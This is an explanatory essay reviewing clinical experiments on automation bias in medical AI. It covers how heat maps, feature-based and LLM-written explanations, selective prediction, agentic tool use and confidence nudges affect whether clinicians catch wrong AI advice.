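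Explanations of medical AI often don't reflect the model exactly. Most are post-hoc, meaning that a second program produces them by studying how a finished model's outputs depend on its inputs. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out the critics' case before answering it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original model. One study found that explanation methods gave reassuring results even for untrained models. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* describes a study of seven methods for producing heat maps for chest X-rays, in which the researchers warned that such maps can mislead. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heat maps do worse than human clinicians.

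Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet we rely on them. This is a fair point if a doctor wants a reason to give a patient, but it is weaker if she wants to catch mistakes, because a plausible reason produced afterwards can hide a mistake, whether it comes from a colleague or a computer.

Even a faithful explanation may not show what went wrong. When CORONET, the COVID-19 tool, wrongly recommended sending two cancer patients home, a chart of the factors it used couldn't show the complications it had left out.

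### Biased models and 457 hospital clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the safety argument directly in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that it ran from April 2022 to January 2023 in 13 American states. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Each participant read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient's lungs can no longer work properly. The cases included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely each of three conditions was to be responsible: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

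The first two cases came without AI. The next six came with an AI's rating for each condition, and according to Miliard, in *JAMA research*, three of the six used a standard model and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. In the last case, a fictional colleague gave advice. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the AI's ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. (AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572 participants, but these two groups add up to 457.)

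| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and the heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Healthcare Dive reports that this recovery was not statistically significant. The heat maps may still have helped slightly, but accuracy was also slightly higher with them when clinicians used the standard model, so there is no sign that they were especially useful for catching errors.

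Most of the damage came from clinicians diagnosing disease in patients who didn't have it. On a ward, a clinician could give antibiotics for pneumonia the patient doesn't have and leave the real cause of the symptoms untreated.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for replacing explanations with ways of verifying an AI's output, makes the explanations look worse than they were. It cites the experiment's finding that biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 points and omits the larger fall of 11.3 points without explanations. The experiment shows that heat maps offered little or no protection against the biased AI, but it does not show that they made clinicians easier to mislead.

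### Why clinicians missed the clue in the bones

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the heat map for a patient who didn't have pneumonia. It highlights the collarbones, ribs and spine because the model was estimating the patient's age from the bones, which become less dense over time. Some participants still diagnosed this patient with pneumonia.

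Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these maps were obviously flawed, since they highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease. The researchers had expected participants to notice this and ignore the predictions.

But the map showed only a location. To discover the bias, a participant had to notice that the colours were on the bones and not in the lungs, work out that bone density was a proxy for age, and conclude that the model was labelling old patients as having pneumonia. Someone who didn't know that a model could behave this way would have had little reason to look for it, and AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. Only 31.6% had used a decision support tool before.

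The heat maps were also crude explanations. The researchers acknowledge that images may be a poor way to describe what a model is doing and that text might work better. Rudin similarly criticizes heat maps in general, saying they do "not explain anything except where the network is looking". If the fault lies mainly with heat maps, other explanations might do better. The experiment's result would still matter a lot in practice, because heat maps are so common in medical imaging.

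Text explanations might not have solved the problem, though. "This patient is over 80, which raises the likelihood of pneumonia" sounds reasonable because older people do get pneumonia more often. The model gave age far too much weight, but a clinician would struggle to see that from one patient. She might notice it after the model diagnosed pneumonia in many elderly patients, but each participant saw only three biased predictions.

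Participants may also have been poorly suited to reading the maps. They were clinicians who decide on treatment, and the researchers note that other clinicians might understand the explanations better. A radiologist, for example, would probably have questioned sooner why a model for detecting pneumonia was highlighting the spine. But participants were answering a web survey, and in a *JAMA* editorial, Rohan Khera and colleagues warn that time pressure at work is likely to make such errors worse.

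### Antidepressants and four kinds of explanation

An earlier experiment tested written explanations in a treatment decision. In August 2019, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in 17 written cases (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021). The clinicians worked without AI on five cases and saw an AI's list of five recommended drugs on the other 12.

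The researchers made up the recommendations. In a third of the cases with AI, the top drug on the list was a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. To score the answers, five experts rated 24 drugs for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0).

Each recommendation came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The placebo explanation was only a statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. The feature-based explanation highlighted four parts of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The third kind gave prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia.

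| Explanation | Score after correct advice | Score after wrong advice | Helpfulness of correct advice (out of 5) | Helpfulness of wrong advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 3.45 | 3.38 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 | 3.54 | 3.48 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 3.54 | 3.36 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without AI and 0.356 with it, although they would have scored 0.667 by always choosing the AI's top recommendation. Correct advice raised their average score by 0.027, which could be due to chance, and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058, which was statistically significant. If these averages are right, a tool would have to be correct about 68% of the time to avoid lowering the average score.

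Clinicians scored 0.262 (confidence interval 0.214 to 0.310) when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation, significantly below their score without AI (p = 0.004). They scored 0.298 (0.250 to 0.345) when wrong advice came without an explanation. These two confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the difference between the scores could easily be chance. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse, but their results don't quite show this, because the relevant comparison is between wrong advice with and without an explanation. As in the Michigan experiment, there is better evidence that the explanation failed to protect clinicians than that it harmed them.

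A list of patient features might fail to help clinicians reject wrong advice because it shows only what the model based its recommendation on, and the reason to reject the drug may be something the model didn't use. The prescribing rules included reasons against drugs as well as for them, and clinicians who saw the rules scored highest after wrong advice. That difference was also too small to be reliable, but it is worth testing in a larger experiment.

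On average, clinicians rated wrong advice slightly less helpful than correct advice (3.40 compared with 3.52), a statistically significant difference. They were about equally confident in their choices either way. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how helpful they found wrong advice, although feature-based explanations, which had the worst scores, received the highest rating.

The results for familiarity with machine learning were puzzling. Clinicians who were not at all familiar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. Yet the more familiar clinicians rated the recommendations as more helpful and scored slightly lower. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card, so some may have overstated their knowledge or answered carelessly.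 The low scores are also a concern, because a clinician who chose a fair drug every time would have scored 0.5, well above the average. Either these clinicians chose badly or they disagreed with the experts about what a good choice was.

### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians can't spot a tool's errors, its developers could try to keep those errors from reaching them. In selective prediction, a tool withholds the outputs most likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the clinician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in nine American states, using 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure.

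Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six had at least one prediction that the researchers had marked for withholding. A random group of 125 clinicians saw these predictions, and the other 134 instead saw the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions affected.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
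|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Failed to treat a condition that was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated a condition that was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points, similar to the fall in diagnostic accuracy in the 2023 experiment. A short search found no independent repeat of the 2023 experiment, so this experiment is the closest thing to a replication of its finding on wrong advice, though it did not test explanations.

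Withholding the predictions stopped the unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed as many conditions as they did when shown wrong advice. They may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction to mean that the patient didn't have pneumonia. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making participants tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction could be either positive or negative. Missed treatment can be more dangerous than unnecessary treatment in these patients, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a tool is safe because it sometimes withholds its output.

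The trade-off could be worse in practice. The researchers already knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction and very few correct ones. A tool in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also account for some of the missed conditions.

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the first group may have less confidence in their judgement, since they usually work under a physician's supervision. The study was too small to test this difference properly, but it deserves attention because few experiments report results for nurses separately.

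### Explanations that did help

Hatherley and colleagues describe a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays used heat maps to catch the AI's errors. With the maps, they were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the AI's predictions alone. They were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, which is consistent with the safety argument.

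This result may differ from the Michigan one because the tasks were different. A lesion has a particular location, which a heat map can show. If the AI reports a lesion and the map highlights a patch where the radiologist sees healthy lung, she can tell that something is wrong without working out what the model was doing. The Michigan participants had to work that out when the map highlighted bones. Radiologists are also better at reading X-rays than hospital physicians and nurse practitioners. Nobody seems to have tested which difference matters more.

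Heat maps don't always help specialists, either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% accurate with a heat map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites another experiment, in which some of the advice was correct and some was wrong. Clinicians did better with explanations when correct advice accepted and wrong advice rejected were counted together. But the review also lists this experiment among three in which problems such as overreliance appeared. These findings can both be true if explanations led clinicians to accept more of both correct and wrong advice, and most of the advice was correct.

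The format of an explanation may affect how often physicians misdiagnose. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) tested several formats by showing physicians one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each. About half of the physicians trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. A box around the relevant area with a written report did best, but 32% of the diagnoses physicians made with it were still false and another 20% were partly false. With only two diagnoses per format, one unusually difficult image could have changed the ranking. Written reports can also make wrong advice more persuasive, so the result needs repeating with more cases.

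Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make clinicians stop and think. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research from 2021 in which people often deferred to an AI's wrong suggestions unless the software prompted them to review the case deliberately. A simple version asks clinicians for their own answer before showing the AI's, but the six breast radiologists who assessed mammograms this way still switched to the AI's wrong answer about a third of the time.

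### Explanations corrected by doctors

Some redesigned explanations could make errors harder to find. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) worked on a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They wanted explanations that doctors would find more complete and sensible than SHAP charts.

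To make the explanations more complete, the researchers used a method that shows the joint effect of two inputs separately. In the earlier sepsis example, lactate alone adds 20 points to the predicted risk, heart rate alone adds 6, and the combination adds another 8. SHAP splits those 8 points equally between the two inputs. The newer method would report them separately, so a doctor could see that the combination matters.

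To make the explanations more sensible, three specialists reviewed them repeatedly, and engineers turned their objections into medical rules. The software then chose the values in each explanation to make this total as small as possible:

mismatch with the model's outputs + λ × violation of the medical rules

The weight λ sets how strongly the rules count, and the researchers gave each rule its own weight. If λ is zero, the explanation follows the model as closely as the method allows. As λ increases, the explanation moves towards what the specialists consider reasonable.

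Junior clinicians chose insulin doses significantly more accurately with this system, senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, and both groups became more confident. The system may suit doctors who mainly want to learn how to adjust insulin.

The rules change the explanation but not the model. Removing an odd item makes the explanation more accurate if the explanation method misrepresented the model, but if the model really does use something irrelevant, removing the item hides the fault from the one person who might have caught it. He and colleagues asked specialists whether the explanations agreed with medical knowledge, but the specialists' answers can't distinguish between these cases. In the intensive care model, rules of this kind would probably have removed the priest's visits from the explanation while the model kept using them.

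## Written explanations from language models

Heat maps and feature scores did little to stop clinicians from following wrong advice. Language models can produce written explanations instead, and several experiments published since late 2025 test whether these work better.

### How a written reason differs from a feature score

A doctor who sees a feature score such as "lactate +24" has to work out the medical argument herself, but a written explanation gives her the argument, so she only has to agree with it.

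*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. A 68-year-old man with a past heart attack has slightly raised LDL cholesterol and very high triglycerides, another blood fat. When asked which of five drugs he should take, the model assigned 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. Its explanation was that he was at very high risk and that atorvastatin has proven benefits for such patients. But the explanation also included the fact that fenofibrate works particularly well against severely raised triglycerides, so the model could have written an equally readable case for fenofibrate from the same blood results.

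The written explanation also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. SHAP values depend at least partly on how the model behaves, but a language model produces its reasons the same way it produces any other text, and it can write a good justification for an answer it reached in some other way. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found such explanations are unfaithful to the model's decision and so give little help in checking its reasoning.

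People's explanations may reveal more about whether an answer is correct than a language model's do. Khanna and colleagues cite work by Graeber, Roth and Schesch in which people's explanations helped correct answers spread more than wrong ones, mainly because the explanations for correct answers were richer. In their mathematical model, Khanna and colleagues assume that a language model's explanations are equally convincing whether its answer is right or wrong. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

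*Augmentation or erosion?* also considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people accept automated advice too readily, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers could test it by presenting the same reasons in polished and in hesitant prose. Khanna and colleagues ran a simpler test of whether adding an explanation changes people's decisions.

### 257 medical students choosing drugs

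The participants were 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, in their fourth to sixth years. Each read 15 cases from a bank of exam questions. Each case had five possible drugs, only one of which was correct. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice, and then divided the points again. About half the students, chosen at random, saw a written explanation with the advice.

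The researchers paid students for accuracy. For each set of probabilities, a student earned, in yuan,

2 − sum over the five drugs of (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for the correct drug and 0 for the others. Putting everything on the correct drug earned 2 yuan, putting everything on a wrong one earned nothing, and giving each drug 20% earned 1.2. Students therefore had a reason to report their real beliefs and not to exaggerate their certainty. They earned about $15 on average for an hour's work.

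The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice, over 3,855 decisions.

| | No explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (73% of decisions) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong (27% of decisions) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Explanations helped students by 6.3 points when the AI was right and harmed them by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 73% of the time, so the average effect was a gain of 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would do more harm than good only with an AI that was right less than about 44% of the time.

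The harm is less certain than the benefit. In an analysis that accounts for each student's repeated answers, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.3 to 8.6 points. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 for the same number of students and decisions. It also reports an overall gain of 3.2 points, which fits a gain of 6.3 better than one of 4.3, so the 4.3 figure may be a mistake.

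Most of the harm from wrong advice occurred even without an explanation. The published averages imply that in the cases the AI got wrong, about a third of students favoured the correct drug before seeing the advice. Afterwards, students who saw no explanation gave that drug an average probability of only 14%, and the explanation lowered this to 9%.

Explanations did the most harm to students who had initially been right and were contradicted by the AI, lowering the probability that they gave the correct drug from 35.7% to 21.3%. Explanations helped students who had been wrong when the AI was right by about the same amount, raising that probability from 74.6% to 88.4%.

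The experiment also showed some students a single recommended drug and others the AI's top two choices with a probability for each. When the AI's advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities makes this harm worse.

That conclusion is doubtful because the difference between the two losses is about the size of its standard error and could easily be chance. Students who saw an explanation with probabilities also did better after wrong advice than those who saw an explanation with a single drug (11.6% compared with 7.3%). Probabilities seem to have helped students a little after wrong advice, perhaps because the AI's second choice was sometimes correct, and explanations may have reduced that benefit.

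### How far the advice should have moved them

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of advice should change a belief. Suppose a patient has one of two possible diagnoses, a doctor gives one of them a probability of 30%, and the AI then names that one. If the AI is right with probability a whichever diagnosis is true, her new belief should be

0.3 × a / [0.3 × a + 0.7 × (1 − a)]

If the AI is right 73% of the time, she should now think its diagnosis is about 54% likely to be correct (0.219 / (0.219 + 0.189)). If she treats the AI as 88.2% accurate, her belief rises to about 76%, and she may stop considering the alternative.

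Khanna and colleagues ran this kind of calculation in reverse, using each student's beliefs before and after the advice to work out how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the change. The last column below shows their averages applied to the example with two diagnoses.

| Advice | Accuracy implied by students' beliefs | A belief of 30% rises to |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 75.8% | 57% |
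| Wrong, with explanation | 79.2% | 62% |
| Right, no explanation | 83.9% | 69% |
| Right, with explanation | 88.2% | 76% |
| (The AI's actual accuracy) | 73% | 54% |

Students treated correct advice with an explanation as 15.2 points more accurate than the AI really was, a figure Khanna and colleagues emphasise. The explanation accounts for only about 4 of those points, because students also overrated correct advice that came without one. The instructions said only that the AI was more than 70% accurate, so assuming 80% was consistent with them.

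A student can also have a good reason to shift her judgment further than the AI's track record justifies. An explanation might remind her that a drug is dangerous for patients with asthma, which gives her a medical reason to change her mind beyond the AI's recommendation. The researchers' calculation leaves this out because it assumes that the explanation adds no information. This doesn't justify the students' response to wrong advice, which explanations also made them treat as about 3 points more accurate.

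Students gave wrong advice less weight than correct advice. Explanations increased reliance on both, but barely changed how well students told them apart, since the gap in implied accuracy was about 8 points without explanations and 9 with them. Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations made students worse at telling them apart, because explanations increased the shift in beliefs more after wrong advice than after correct advice. But students had further to move after wrong advice, because they initially disagreed with it more often.

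The actual task had five options, which makes the AI's advice stronger evidence. The researchers assumed that the AI's mistakes fall evenly on the four wrong drugs. It would then rarely recommend any particular wrong drug, so a student who was 30% confident in the drug it recommended should become 82% confident. In practice, an AI probably makes most of its mistakes by choosing the most tempting wrong answer. If so, the students should have changed their beliefs less than the researchers calculated, which means they overrelied on the AI more than the researchers estimated.

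Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI is confident, or only to less skilled users. Confidence would have been a poor guide in this experiment, because GPT-4o was right in 74.4% of the cases where it was confident enough to qualify, barely more than its 73.4% overall. Selecting users by skill is more promising, because the students who were most accurate before seeing the advice tended to lose the most accuracy when it was wrong. However, that pattern was too weak to be statistically reliable, and a hospital would have to keep testing its doctors to select them this way.

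### Laypeople, students and experienced doctors

In a study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xuhai Xu and colleagues compared nearly 800 people with different amounts of medical training, from members of the public to primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), reports that explanations from a language model affected laypeople most. Their diagnostic accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong.

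If both figures are percentage points measured against the same baseline, explanations would help laypeople on average only if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. The threshold for the Wuhan students was lower, at 44%, which fits the idea that medical knowledge offers some protection.

The effect was much weaker among physicians. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians' accuracy "held steady" even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale, but it gives no figures, so it isn't clear how much they gained from explanations of correct advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu thinks this is because experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

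Even experienced doctors were more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement, particularly if it came with a written explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that accuracy held steady after wrong advice, unless that finding is an average over both orders of suggestion and judgement or describes doctors who judged the case first.

The results from Wuhan therefore probably overstate how far experienced doctors would be misled. Khanna and colleagues expect the opposite, because practising doctors are short of time and may have to take more on trust. Time pressure could well matter, but when Xu and colleagues compared students with experienced doctors directly, the students were more easily misled. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists also resisted wrong advice better than inexperienced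 ones, though they still followed a lot of it.

Students' results may be a better guide to how junior doctors would respond. Every student in Wuhan committed to an answer first and wrong explanations still influenced them, so this step isn't a complete safeguard. Asking doctors to judge first may also make diagnostic suggestions less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which such suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early, but hardly helped once the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

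### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and CT or MRI scans. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One kind was a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third gave step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

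| | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (top diagnosis) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text accompanying the wrong diagnosis was itself accurate.

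Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The reasoning did much better at this than a list of five possible diagnoses, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. They still scored 7.2 points higher with the reasoning, which seems to be mostly because they accepted correct advice more often and received slightly better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis.

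To remove the second advantage, the researchers looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists got 94.0% of these cases right with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning no longer had a statistically significant effect. But this comparison leaves out the cases where the format might have mattered most, so the reasoning may still help.

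The experiment is more encouraging than the one in Wuhan because step-by-step reasoning didn't noticeably increase radiologists' acceptance of wrong diagnoses. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases when it gave this reasoning, and these weren't all the same cases it got wrong in the other formats. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more often was likely to raise their scores.

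Radiologists found all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, even though they usually followed the list's top diagnosis when it was wrong.

### An AI that shows its tools

Some language models can now search the literature, use clinical calculators or examine part of an image while working on an answer. Developers call a system that decides when to use such tools "agentic". If the system shows the guideline or calculation it used, a doctor can check it herself, which she can't do with a purely verbal argument.

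*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a young woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, OpenAI's o3 model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it searched for whether adenosine was safe in asthma, found a guideline that warned against it, and correctly changed its answer to verapamil.

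Three American physicians assessed answers to 315 cases like this one. They compared the reasoning of o3 with and without its tools, then ranked the final answers from both versions and from GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer ranked first | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Correct answers ranked below first | 4.6% | 52.9% | |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 23.9% | 27.4% | |

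The physicians also preferred the reasoning with tools in 84% of cases, and in 90% of those about treatment. They favoured it most often because it cited literature or guidelines. They rejected it most often because it was circular, and in other cases because it misapplied the relevant evidence it had found.

Yan and colleagues measured physicians' stated trust, not their observed reliance. The physicians ranked final answers by which they would be willing to adopt, and Yan and colleagues call this ranking "behavioral trust". The physicians didn't diagnose anyone, or change a diagnosis after seeing the AI's.

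The study also can't show that seeing the tool use made physicians trust the answers more. o3 was right in 35% of cases with tools and, according to the published figures, about 22% without them, so physicians may have preferred the answers because they were better. To isolate the effect of seeing the tool use, researchers would have to give all physicians the same answers and reasoning but show the tool use to only some of them.

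The figures for misplaced trust are also hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues count a wrong answer ranked first as overreliance, but physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong. The researchers also count a correct answer ranked second as unwarranted distrust, even if the answer ranked first was correct too. Physicians still distinguished correct answers from wrong ones fairly well. For o3 with tools, they ranked about 95% of the correct answers first, compared with 24% of the wrong ones.

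The study included only three physicians, so one person's preferences could have shaped the results. Yan and colleagues collected the answers in June 2025 and chose o3 because newer models hide much of their tool use from the user. Doctors using those models may therefore be able to check less than the physicians in this study could.

### A warning beside the advice

A tool can also show doctors how likely its advice is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each assessed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

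The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a "nudge" with two parts. The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, which was the same for every case. The second was a numerical rating of the particular recommendation, with a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the researchers planned to choose the light's colour using three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). Each model would give its confidence in the recommendation as a percentage. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy were 90%, an average confidence of 85% would give a red light.

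Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who marked the answers didn't know which group each physician was in. According to the registry entry, the score covers the alternatives a physician considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

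This is good evidence that the nudge improved physicians' work, but less direct evidence that it reduced overreliance. The abstract doesn't report separate results for correct and incorrect recommendations, so some of the gain could have come from physicians following the correct ones more confidently. A physician could also score higher by listing better alternatives while still accepting the wrong diagnosis.

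The trial doesn't show whether doctors use a stated accuracy figure, because everyone who saw the figure also saw the light. The light probably had more effect, since it varied from case to case.

The light may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital. Researchers planted the errors, and other language models may detect planted errors fairly easily. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material may make the same one and rate the bad advice highly, and one of the three planned raters was GPT-5.1 itself.
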